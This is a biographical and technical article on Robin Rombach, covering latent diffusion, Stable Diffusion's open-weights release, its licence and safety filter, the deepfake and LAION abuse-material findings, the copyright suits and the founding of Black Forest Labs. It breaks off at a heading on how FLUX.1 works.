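# Robin Rombach: from Björn Ommer's research group to Black Forest Labs

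## Physics studies and research in Björn Ommer's group, 2013 to 2021

Robin Rombach is a German computer scientist who co-developed latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He now runs Black Forest Labs, a Freiburg company that makes image and video models. His career is relevant to the debate over open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) because he helped invent the technique, helped release models built on it to the public, and now argues for openness before heads of government. In his speech to G7 leaders, printed in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), he traced the company's research back to "universities in Germany".

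### From physics to computer vision

Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg University from 2013 to 2020, according to SIGGRAPH Asia's *Robin Rombach*, a speaker biography from his time at Stability AI. In 2020 he began a doctorate in computer science at Heidelberg under Björn Ommer, and in 2021 he moved with Ommer's research group to LMU Munich. London Tech Week's *Robin Rombach*, written for a June 2026 appearance, adds that his physics degree was a master's.

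The available biographies and paper list don't confirm whether Rombach finished his doctorate. The London biography says that he "pursued his PhD at LMU Munich", which could be true whether or not he completed it, and the SIGGRAPH biography gives only the start. LMU Munich's publication list for him, as of 16 November 2024, has ten conference papers and no dissertation. This is only weak evidence that he didn't finish, since the list is not a thesis catalogue. The catalogues of LMU, Heidelberg and the German National Library could settle the question.

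Ommer's group is called CompVis. Ommer wrote his dissertation at ETH Zurich on how objects decompose into parts, then worked at Berkeley before becoming a professor at Heidelberg, according to Ommer Lab's *Prof. Dr. Björn Ommer*. The group's interests range from image generation to the digital humanities. Ommer Lab also lists "invertible deep models for explainable AI", the topic of Rombach's earliest published work.

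Two colleagues in Ommer's group, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann, later founded Black Forest Labs with Rombach. Esser was publishing with Ommer before Rombach was. The earliest paper on LMU Munich's list for Esser, from 2018, describes a network that separates an object's shape from its appearance, so that a user can change one and keep the other. Esser is also first author of the VQGAN paper described below. Blattmann's first joint paper with Rombach, in 2021, used invertible networks to turn a still image into a video. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper that made the group famous, lists Rombach and Blattmann as equal contributors. Its other authors are Dominik Lorenz, Esser and Ommer. By the time of the conference version, Esser's affiliation was Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, according to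 the project page (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022). Author lists are a rough guide to who did what, and no public source divides the credit more finely.

### Generative models, autoencoders and diffusion

A generative image model learns from a collection of pictures and then produces new ones that could plausibly have belonged to the collection. This is difficult because pictures contain so many values. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three per pixel (red, green and blue), or 786,432 in total, and the model has to get them right in combination, since even a well-drawn eye ruins a face if it is in the wrong place.

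An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that array. Training makes the rebuilt image closer to the original, so the array has to keep the information the decoder needs to rebuild it. Each array is called a latent, and the space of all possible arrays is the latent space.

Compression alone does not generate new images. Decoding random numbers mostly produces unrecognizable images, because only a small part of the latent space corresponds to realistic ones. A second model therefore has to learn which latents are plausible. VQGAN and latent diffusion both use this two-part design, but they differ in how much they compress images and in what kind of model they use for the second part.

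That model is a transformer in VQGAN and a diffusion model in latent diffusion. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, builds its output one piece at a time. Researchers train a diffusion model by adding varying amounts of random noise to images, up to the point where only noise is left, and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. LMU Munich's *Structures in the fog* compares this to picking out shapes in fog.

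### Invertible networks, 2020

Rombach's first papers with Esser and Ommer were about understanding existing networks. An ordinary image classifier discards information as it processes an image. By the last layer, it may still register that the image shows a dog but retain very little about the lighting or background, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to see what was discarded. In an invertible network, every step has an exact inverse, so each output corresponds to exactly one input.

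*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) used an invertible network to map another model's hidden representation to factors that a person can recognise. Because the map runs both ways, a researcher can change one factor, map back, and see how the altered representation affects the original model. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) recovered the variations that a classifier has learned to ignore, so that both these and the information it kept could be shown as images. A third paper that year used invertible networks conditioned on extra input to translate between the latent spaces of different models.

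Although none of this work was a practical image generator, it got the three of them used to building on a trained latent space by adding a separate network on top. Both of the later methods work that way.

### VQGAN: pictures as sequences of parts

*Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer put online in December 2020, introduced VQGAN (vector-quantised generative adversarial network). They wanted to use a transformer to generate images. Transformers handle sequences of symbols well, but an image taken pixel by pixel makes a sequence too long to be practical, so they first converted the image into a short sequence.

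The encoder shrinks the image in each direction, for example by a factor of 16. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels then becomes a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each holding a vector, a short list of numbers. The system replaces each vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors learned during training. The picture is now represented by 256 whole numbers, each the index of a codebook entry. The VQGAN versions that Rombach and colleagues later used for comparison had codebooks of 1,024 and 16,384 entries.

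The decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Scoring that picture pixel by pixel against the original favours blur, because where the exact position of a hair is uncertain, a grey smear has the lowest average error. VQGAN therefore adds two other scores. A perceptual loss compares the two pictures through the internal features of a network already trained to recognise images, so texture and structure count for more than exact pixel values. An adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, a network trained alongside the autoencoder to tell real image patches from rebuilt ones. The autoencoder scores better the more often the discriminator mistakes rebuilt patches for real ones, which discourages blur because smeared patches are easy to detect.

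With the autoencoder finished, the transformer learns the order of the parts. It reads the grid row by row as a sequence $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{256}$ and learns the probability of each index given the ones before it:

$$p(s) = \prod_{i} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Generation means drawing an index, adding it to the sequence, drawing the next, and handing the full grid to the decoder.

The weak point is the amount of computation the transformer needs. Its attention mechanism relates positions in the sequence in pairs, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. Shrinking the image by a factor of 8 instead of 16 would give 1,024 cells instead of 256, and sixteen times as many pairs. The image must therefore be heavily compressed, which loses detail that no transformer can restore. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score where lower is better, measures how far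 the statistics of a set of generated or rebuilt images are from those of real ones. Images rebuilt by VQGAN at factor 16 with the larger codebook scored 4.98, while those rebuilt by an autoencoder of similar design at factor 4 scored 0.58.

In August 2021, Esser, Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer introduced ImageBART, which ran a kind of diffusion process on the codebook indices and still used transformers to reverse it. It was large, at 3.5 billion parameters, but on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) it had a worse FID than VQGAN with its transformer, 21.19 against 17.04, when neither model's outputs were filtered. In its next paper, the group stopped modelling images as sequences.

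### Latent diffusion: the method

By 2021 diffusion models were producing some of the best images of any method, but they required more computing power than most university groups had. Rombach and colleagues cite training times of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, then a common data-centre GPU, and about five days on a newer A100 to generate 50,000 samples. Wider access was an explicit motive for their work. Their paper has a passage headed "Democratizing High-Resolution Image Synthesis", and Ommer Lab's *Image and Video Synthesis* describes making the technology more widely available as a long-standing goal of the group.

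They argued that a diffusion model in pixel space uses most of its computation on detail that people can't see. Most of the information in a digital image is fine, high-frequency detail. A trained model first has to account for that detail (they call this perceptual compression) and only then for what the picture shows and how its parts fit together (semantic compression). Researchers could already reweight the training objective so that imperceptible detail counted for less, but the network still had to process every pixel at every step, in training and in use. An autoencoder could remove the detail once, with little computation, and leave the semantic content to the diffusion model.

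Training therefore has two stages. The authors first train an autoencoder much like VQGAN's, with the same perceptual and adversarial losses. They regularise the latents only lightly, either by nudging them towards a standard normal distribution with a weight of about one in a million, or by using a codebook layer moved into the decoder. They then fix the autoencoder and train a diffusion model on the latents. The diffusion model works on a two-dimensional grid with a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, so it doesn't need a short sequence and the compression can stay mild. One autoencoder can also serve many diffusion models.

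At a factor of 8, with four numbers per cell, the encoder turns the 512 by 512 colour image into a 64 by 64 by 4 array. The array holds 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image's 786,432.

For each training example the system encodes an image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, picks a step $t$ at random, and mixes in noise:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the same shape as the latent. The fixed values $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise remain at step $t$, with more noise as $t$ grows. The network sees the noisy latent and has to predict the noise. Its loss is

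$$L_{LDM} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, the double bars with the small 2s mean the sum of squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images, noise and steps. The step $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, which was 1,000 in these experiments. Predicting the noise may seem an odd way to learn about pictures, but it amounts to predicting the clean latent: anyone who knows $z_t$ and the noise can solve the mixing equation for $z$. The pixel-space loss is identical with $x_t$ in place of $z_t$, so the whole change lies in what the network gets to work on.

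To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise in latent space and applies the network repeatedly. The paper's experiments mostly used 100 to 250 steps, with a sampler that skips most of the thousand steps. The decoder runs once, at the end.

Text comes in through cross-attention. A separate transformer $\tau_\theta$ turns the prompt $y$ into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. At several layers of the U-Net, every location in the image computes a query $Q$ from its own features, and every piece of text supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$:

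$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each image location matches each piece of text. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives a weighted mix of the values, so a patch where an animal is forming can draw mostly on the word "fox" and a patch of ground mostly on "snow". In the loss, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))$, and the text encoder and the U-Net train together. The mechanism is not specific to text and also works with class labels and layouts of labelled boxes.

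LSGM had already put diffusion in a latent space earlier in 2021, but it trained the autoencoder and the generative model jointly, which requires carefully balancing faithful reconstruction against ease of generation. Rombach and his colleagues avoided this by training the two separately. On CelebA-HQ, a standard set of celebrity faces, their model achieved an FID of 5.11 against LSGM's 7.22, where lower is better.

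### Results and costs

"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" compares ImageNet models with compression factors of 1 (plain pixels), 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, each trained on a single A100 for two million steps and with about the same number of parameters. Factors 1 and 2 learned slowly. Factor 32 stopped improving early because the autoencoder had already lost too much. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well, and at the end of training factor 8 was 38 FID points better than plain pixels. Part of that gap arose because the pixel model trained on 7 images per step and the factor-8 model on 64. The experiment therefore compares what each method can achieve on one GPU, not what each learns from equal data. That seems fair to me for a paper about reducing compute, but 38 points would overstate the difference in any other setting.

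The main rival was ADM, a pixel-space diffusion model by Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI. Rombach and colleagues give these figures for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. "Guided" means an extra signal pushes each sample harder towards its label.

| Model | FID | Parameters | Training cost (V100-days) | Images per second on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 10.94 | 554 million | 916 | 0.12 |
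| Latent diffusion, factor 4 | 10.56 | 400 million | 271 | 0.7 |
| ADM, guided | 4.59 | 608 million | 962 | 0.07 |
| ADM, guided, with upsampler | 3.85 | not given | 349 | not given |
| Latent diffusion, factor 4, guided | 3.60 | 400 million | 271 | 0.4 |

Latent diffusion took less than a third of the compute needed to train plain ADM and scored slightly better, but it took only a little less than the version of ADM that makes a small image and then enlarges it. The authors list the factor-4 autoencoder separately, at 29 V100-days, and including it brings latent diffusion to 300 V100-days, against 349 for that version of ADM. They also trained on A100s and converted the times using an assumed speed ratio of 2.2, so small differences mean little. Guidance reduced the variety of the images. Recall, a measure of how much of the real range of images a model covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48 with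 guidance.

The 48-fold reduction in numbers also does not make training 48 times faster. One test used inpainting, where the model fills in a missing region, to compare training on pixels with training on factor-4 latents. The latents had one-sixteenth as many numbers, but training was only about three times as fast, and FID fell from 24.74 to roughly 15. The speedup was a big gain for a small laboratory, though much less than 16-fold.

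Other results were mixed. On photographs of bedrooms, ADM scored better, 1.90 to 2.95, but took about four times as much compute to train. The best generative adversarial networks, which pair a generator with a discriminator and need only one pass per image, still scored better on churches and on one set of faces. For text, the researchers trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters on LAION-400M, 400 million captioned images from the web. With guidance, it scored 12.63 on a standard captioning dataset, close to the 12.24 of OpenAI's GLIDE, which has 6 billion parameters. The text model and the ImageNet figures in the table come from a revision of the paper. The December 2021 version had a smaller text model and did not use the same form of guidance.

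Newer image models surpassed all these scores long ago. The work's lasting contribution was to show that a small group could train a competitive model on modest hardware, which also made the later Stable Diffusion models possible.

### Limitations and risks the authors named

The authors listed two technical limits. Generating images step by step was still slower than the single pass of an adversarial network. Even with mild compression, the autoencoder also loses some detail, which can become the bottleneck in tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. They suspected that their own models for enlarging images were already limited by this loss.

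In discussing the effects on society, they called generative models "a double-edged sword". They wrote that cheaper training and use would open the technology to more people, but would also make it easier to spread manipulated images, misinformation and spam. They singled out deepfakes, which they said affect women disproportionately.

They also warned that generative models can reveal their training data, which is serious when the data include personal information collected without consent, and said that nobody yet fully understood how far this applied to diffusion models of images. This is more careful than LMU's later article, which describes Stable Diffusion's images as inventions and not copies. They noted that such models tend to reproduce or worsen biases in their data, and cited a short 2020 workshop paper on the subject by Esser, Rombach and Ommer, which also appears in Heidelberg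 University's *Publications*. They left open whether their own combination of an adversarial autoencoder with a diffusion model distorted the data further.

The paper's discussion of risks proposes no safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for a fuller treatment of the ethics. One of the paper's stated contributions is the release of the pretrained autoencoders and diffusion models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for anyone to reuse.

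## Stable Diffusion and the years at Stability AI, 2022 to March 2024

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model trained with far more computing power than Rombach's university group had used before. Stability AI, a London start-up founded by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, supplied the computers. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* named Patrick Esser, by then at Runway, and Rombach, still at LMU Munich, as leaders of the work. The training data came from LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images.

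### Computing and training

The README in the CompVis/stable-diffusion repository calls Stability's contribution "a generous compute donation". In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Rombach and Esser report using 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs hosted by Amazon Web Services in the eastern United States. They ran 256 GPUs at once, which works out to about 24 days. Mostaque valued the compute at $600,000 at market prices. It was about fifty times the compute used for the group's best ImageNet model, by the group's own conversion between chips.

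Accounts differ on when Stability paid Amazon. According to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), which summarises a Forbes investigation, three former employees said that AWS had threatened to cut off the company over millions in unpaid bills. Mostaque replied that there had been "payment timing issues", all resolved by August. But *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) cites a former employee who said that Stability cleared its backlog only after the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed invested. Their deal closed on 19 September 2022, a month after the model's release. If the employee is right, Stability may have used venture capital to pay part of the training bill after the model was already out.

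The new model used a finished text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. Rombach and Esser left it unchanged and trained only the U-Net, which has 860 million parameters. They started with images of 256 by 256 pixels, moved to 512 by 512, and then narrowed the data to pictures that an automatic scorer rated as attractive and unlikely to carry a watermark. In the last stage they blanked out the caption for a tenth of the examples, so the network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

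$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt $y$. The default was 7.5, which makes the picture follow the prompt much more closely.

### Open weights, the licence and the filter

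On 10 August 2022 Stability AI announced access to Stable Diffusion for about 1,000 researchers, ActuIA reported. More than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. CompVis limited downloads to academics "to prevent misuse and harm", but the AI Incident Database records reports that the model leaked on the message board 4chan before its release, and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. On 22 August the developers let anyone download it.

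In this kind of release, called open weights, the developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, for download, under a licence that may still restrict their use. A week after Stable Diffusion's release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing". People who download weights can run and alter them on their own machines, and the developer can't take them back. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on many gaming PCs. Its rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's servers, so the company could refuse a prompt or close an account.

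The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), carries a copyright line for "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". It grants a free and irrevocable right to use the model, including commercially, but prohibits using it to break the law, exploit minors, harass or defame people, spread false information in order to harm others, give medical advice, or predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions.

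The model card Rombach and Esser wrote is stricter than the licence. It describes the model as "intended for research purposes only" and unfit for products without additional safety measures. Its list of misuses includes impersonating people without their consent, which the licence doesn't mention. A company could therefore comply with the licence while ignoring the advice of the people who trained the model.

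Enforcement was the other weakness. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a post on the lawyer Kyle Mitchell's blog, points out that some people ignore licence terms, that lawyers are expensive, and that a successful lawsuit may yield little more than a promise to stop. Mitchell concludes that developers should know what they expect from such terms, not that the terms are worthless.

The release also included a safety filter, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes as on by default, with settings that users could "readily" adjust. The filter compared each finished picture with a fixed set of concepts and blacked out close matches. Later in 2022, Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered it and found that it targeted sexual content but not violence. Users could remove the filter because it ran as separate code after the image was complete. Stability tried a different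 approach in version 2.0, released that November, by filtering explicit images out of the training data. Users can't switch off that filtering, though further training can undo its effect.

### The dispute over credit

After Stable Diffusion became famous, the partners disagreed about who deserved credit for it. According to PetaPixel, Björn Ommer told Forbes that Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it" and had joined only later. He complained that a company with a large press department can "rebrand history". Mostaque answered that Stability had repeatedly described itself in public as a collaborator alongside the LMU group and Runway.

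Runway and Stability clashed in October 2022, when Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread opened by a member of Hugging Face's staff, julien-c wrote that Stability had asked Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, to take them down as a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied there that Esser and Rombach had developed the model and that the existing licence covered it, and thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability then withdrew its request. Daniel Jeffries, a Stability executive at the time, wrote that the company had been holding the version back because regulators and others were worried about misuse.

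Much of this disagreement comes from using one name for both the latent diffusion method and the model released in August 2022. Ommer is right about the method, which his group published in 2021 without Stability. But the model would not have existed in that form without Stability's computers. Ommer acknowledged this at the time in LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), crediting the extra computing power and training examples with making it "one of the most powerful image synthesis algorithms". The group's own project page blurs the distinction by giving "LDM & Stable Diffusion" as alternative names for the same work. On version 1.5, Runway had the better case, since the licence allowed anyone to distribute modified versions and Stability dropped its objection within a day or so.

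### Rombach's post at Stability AI

Rombach probably joined Stability AI in the autumn of 2022. The August announcement lists him under LMU Munich, which still called him a doctoral researcher on 1 September. Stability listed him under its own name when it announced version 2.0 on 24 November. He could have started earlier, since a doctoral student can also hold a job.

His title at Stability is less certain. SIGGRAPH Asia calls him a "research scientist" in a biography that mentions Stable Diffusion 3 and so dates from 2024 or later. RAISE Summit and London Tech Week, both writing after he founded his own company, say "research director". He may have been promoted late, or the later biographies may describe his job more generously. Either way, he was senior. He is the last author on all four main papers below, a position that usually goes to the person who supervised the work.

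### SDXL and Stable Video Diffusion

SDXL, which Dustin Podell, Rombach and colleagues described in July 2023, kept the latent diffusion design but made the U-Net about three times larger and added a second text encoder. Discarding every image smaller than 256 pixels would have removed 39% of the training data, and enlarging small images would have trained the model to produce blur. So the team kept the small images and gave the network each image's original size as an input, which let users request the look of a large image. They also gave it each image's crop position, because cropping the training images had led earlier versions to generate pictures with heads cut off.

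In a comparison by human raters, SDXL with an additional refining model won 48% of the votes and SDXL alone won 37%, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 got less than 8% each. SDXL nevertheless had a worse FID score than its predecessors. Rombach and his coauthors took this as evidence that FID had stopped tracking which images people prefer. That conclusion favored their own model, but SDXL's margin in the human vote was large.

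*Stable Video Diffusion*, by Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues, followed in November 2023. They built the video model from an image model by adding layers that relate frames over time. Training used still images first, then a large collection of video, and finally a small set of high-quality clips. Most of the paper is about choosing the training data. They started with 580 million clips and removed those with little motion, too much on-screen text or poor visual quality, which left 152 million. Raters preferred models trained on the filtered clips. Stability released versions that turn a still image into 14 or 25 frames, at first for research use only.

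### Generation in one to four steps

The original latent diffusion paper had listed slow, step-by-step generation as a limitation. Distillation trains a model to do in a few steps what an existing model does in many. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, also from November 2023, Axel Sauer, Dominik Lorenz, Blattmann and Rombach reduced the number of steps to between one and four. Sauer had written a doctoral thesis on generative adversarial networks and joined Stability to work on fast image generation, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*.

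Their student network starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model and learns from two signals. One comes from a discriminator, which penalises blur as it did in VQGAN. For the other, the researchers add noise to the student's picture, have the original model (the teacher) remove it, and penalise the student for the difference between the two pictures. This keeps the student close to what the teacher learned about composition and prompts. At 512 by 512 pixels, raters preferred the images the student made in four steps to those its teacher, SDXL, made in 50, though the student's images tended to be less varied. Stability released the model as SDXL Turbo.

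A follow-up in March 2024 moved the discriminator into latent space. Training no longer had to decode every image into pixels, so the method could work on larger images and larger models, including Stable Diffusion 3.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and rectified flow

Stability previewed Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024. The paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, followed in early March, with Esser, who had by then moved from Runway to Stability, as first author. Stable Diffusion 3 changed both the path from noise to image and the network that follows that path.

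Rectified flow was not the team's invention. Xingchao Liu and colleagues had introduced it in 2022, and other groups had developed closely related methods. It mixes the clean latent $z$ and the noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t = 0$ there is only picture and at $t = 1$ only noise. Along the line, the latent changes at a constant rate, $\epsilon - z$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict that rate:

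$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

To make an image, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted rate. Many pairs of picture and noise pass through the same mixture, so the network can only predict the average of their rates. The route therefore bends and takes several steps, whereas one step would be enough if the final picture were known. A straighter route loses less accuracy when the steps are large.

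The average is hardest to predict in the middle of the line. Near either end, the network can do well by combining its input with a simple overall average. The team therefore sampled middle values of $t$ more often in training, drawing $u$ from a standard normal distribution and setting $t = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$.

They then compared 61 combinations of training objective and noise schedule on two datasets, with the same network throughout. The version of rectified flow that sampled middle values of $t$ more often ranked best overall. Plain rectified flow, with $t$ drawn evenly, did worse than the noise prediction that Rombach and colleagues had used in 2021, so the gain depended on the change in sampling as well as the straight line.

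The new model used a transformer instead of the U-Net. The transformer has separate weights for text and images, but information passes between them in both directions in every attention layer. In the older design, information passed only from text to image. The team trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the error on held-out data fell steadily as size increased. In Stability's own tests, human raters put the largest model ahead of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6 at following prompts and rendering text. The company released the first weights in June 2024, after Rombach had left.

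### Deepfakes and child abuse images

Critics had objected to the release in advance. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* reported on 18 August 2022 that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. The best later evidence of scale is a 2025 study by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute. They counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to produce deepfakes of identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many were small add-ons to Stable Diffusion that someone can train at home from about 20 photographs. They did not count victims, and some of the variants build on later models, including FLUX. Still, the harm depends directly on open weights, because nobody can train such an add-on for a model that stays on a company's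 server.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the image links in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is illegal, so Thiel worked without viewing it. He used LAION's own scores to select links likely to be explicit and had them checked against PhotoDNA, a database of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He then searched for similar entries and sent candidates to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for verification. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel considered the total an undercount because many links were dead and fingerprints can match only known images.

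The number of entries, a few thousand among more than five billion, doesn't measure how much the images affected any model's output. Thiel argued that the larger danger was that a model could combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about explicit adult images. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safeguards.

LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Stability replied that it had trained its models on a filtered subset. This is a weak defence for the first versions, because the filters Rombach and Esser list for them concern language, image size, attractiveness and watermarks. They did warn in the model card that the data contained adult material.

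Mostaque told The Verge in 2022 that users were responsible for acting legally and ethically, and that the benefits would outweigh the harm. Ommer told LMU Munich that if the risk of misuse justified secrecy, "only a small handful of tech companies" could continue the research. Neither argument does much to help people depicted in deepfakes.

Rombach said little in public on the subject at the time. At the launch, he and Esser said they were "excited to see what will be built with the current models". The model card is his most substantial statement on risk from this period. The licence published under his and Esser's names explains the reasoning for openness as an attempt "to strike a balance" between open and responsible development.

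### The copyright cases

The developers also acknowledged in the model card that they had not removed duplicate pictures from the training data, and that the model had memorised some of them. In January 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured this by generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, and found 109 near-copies. Such copying was rare even under conditions chosen to provoke it.

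That month three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in California for training on their work without consent. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in October 2023 but let the artists amend it. They added Runway as a defendant, and in August 2024 he found the main copyright claims plausible enough to proceed, without ruling on their merits.

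Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability in London. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. According to the model card, the computing was done in the United States. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, holding that the model's weights do not store Getty's pictures and so are not an infringing copy. The court gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling. Getty won on a narrow trade mark point because early versions of the model sometimes reproduced its watermark. The court did not decide whether training a model in Britain on such pictures would be lawful. Getty has a separate case in the United States.

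Some of the opposition came from inside Stability. Mathews and Garfinkle report that Ed Newton-Rex, who ran its audio work, left in 2023 over the company's position on copyright.

### Departure, March 2024

On 20 March 2024 Forbes and Sifted reported that Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz had left Stability AI. The company confirmed one of the three departures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024). Esser was not named but also left later.

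The company was short of money by then. SiliconANGLE cites a Bloomberg report from November 2023 that it was spending $8 million a month, a rate that would use up its $101 million funding round in about a year. It had tried and failed to raise more at a valuation of about $4 billion, then took $50 million from the chipmaker Intel as a convertible note, according to VentureBeat. Mathews and Garfinkle found in company documents that Lightspeed had told Stability's leadership that it was surprised by the cash position and that recent figures did not match earlier ones. In October 2023 Coatue demanded in a letter that Mostaque resign. He stayed because he controlled a majority of the votes. More than ten senior people left within a year, Sifted reported.

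These problems plausibly explain Rombach's exit, but reporters inferred the link, and none of the March reports quotes him on his reasons. VentureBeat relays a complaint about Stability's efforts to make money from its models, but attributes it to another departing employee, Tyler Saltsman. That August, on a podcast run by the investment firm a16z, Rombach, Blattmann and Esser talked about their path from Stability to their own company.

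Mostaque resigned on 23 March, three days after the news of the researchers' departure. He said the decision was his own and that he wanted to work on decentralised AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned amid the investors' campaign to remove him and the continuing loss of senior staff. Two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, took over as interim heads, and within a month Stability was laying off staff in Britain.

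## Founding Black Forest Labs and releasing FLUX, 2024 to 2025

Rombach, Blattmann and Esser founded Black Forest Labs in 2024, within months of leaving Stability AI. *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, an article by GTAI, the agency that promotes Germany to foreign businesses, names seven more founders: Jonas Müller, Sumith Kulal, Tim Dockhorn, Axel Sauer, Dominik Lorenz, Frederic Boesel and Harry Saini. All ten co-wrote the Stable Diffusion 3 paper. By June 2025, fourteen of that paper's seventeen authors had published under the company's name.

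### Freiburg and the choice of a chief executive

Rombach told the newspaper Handelsblatt that settling in Freiburg was "the best thing that we have done so far", mainly because it helps the team concentrate. In Silicon Valley, he argued, AI companies compete endlessly for the same people, which drives up salaries and distracts teams from their work. He also said that the University of Freiburg had produced two of the most influential works related to the company's technology. One is probably the U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues published there in 2015 and which Rombach's group later used in latent diffusion.

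"We are not like an exotic, southern-German local AI company," Rombach told the magazine fDi Intelligence, adding that the goal was to make the best AI technology in the world. GTAI has an obvious interest in repeating his praise of Freiburg. The company also has a second headquarters in San Francisco, which fits his statement that a company doesn't need to be "only" in a major tech hub.

There seems to be no public account of how the founders chose Rombach as chief executive. In August 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz listed him, Blattmann and Esser equally as cofounders. A 2025 conference programme listed him as "co-founder and CEO". He was a natural candidate because he had been the last author on the team's main papers at Stability.

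### The launch, August 2024

The company announced its plans and released its first models on 1 August 2024. It had raised $31 million in a seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Other backers included General Catalyst, the Oculus co-founder Brendan Iribe, the former Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Ovitz also joined the advisory board, as did Matthias Bethge, a German researcher who helped invent neural style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another.

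In the launch announcement, Black Forest Labs (2024) said it aimed to build "the industry standard for generative media". It called wide access to models a "core belief", arguing that access encourages innovation and makes the technology more transparent. It also wanted to "enhance trust in the safety of these models". It planned to release a video generator "for all" next.

The investors made a narrower commercial case. In *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) compared visual AI to a supply chain in which Black Forest Labs would make the underlying models and other companies would turn them into products without needing their own researchers.

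### How FLUX.1 works

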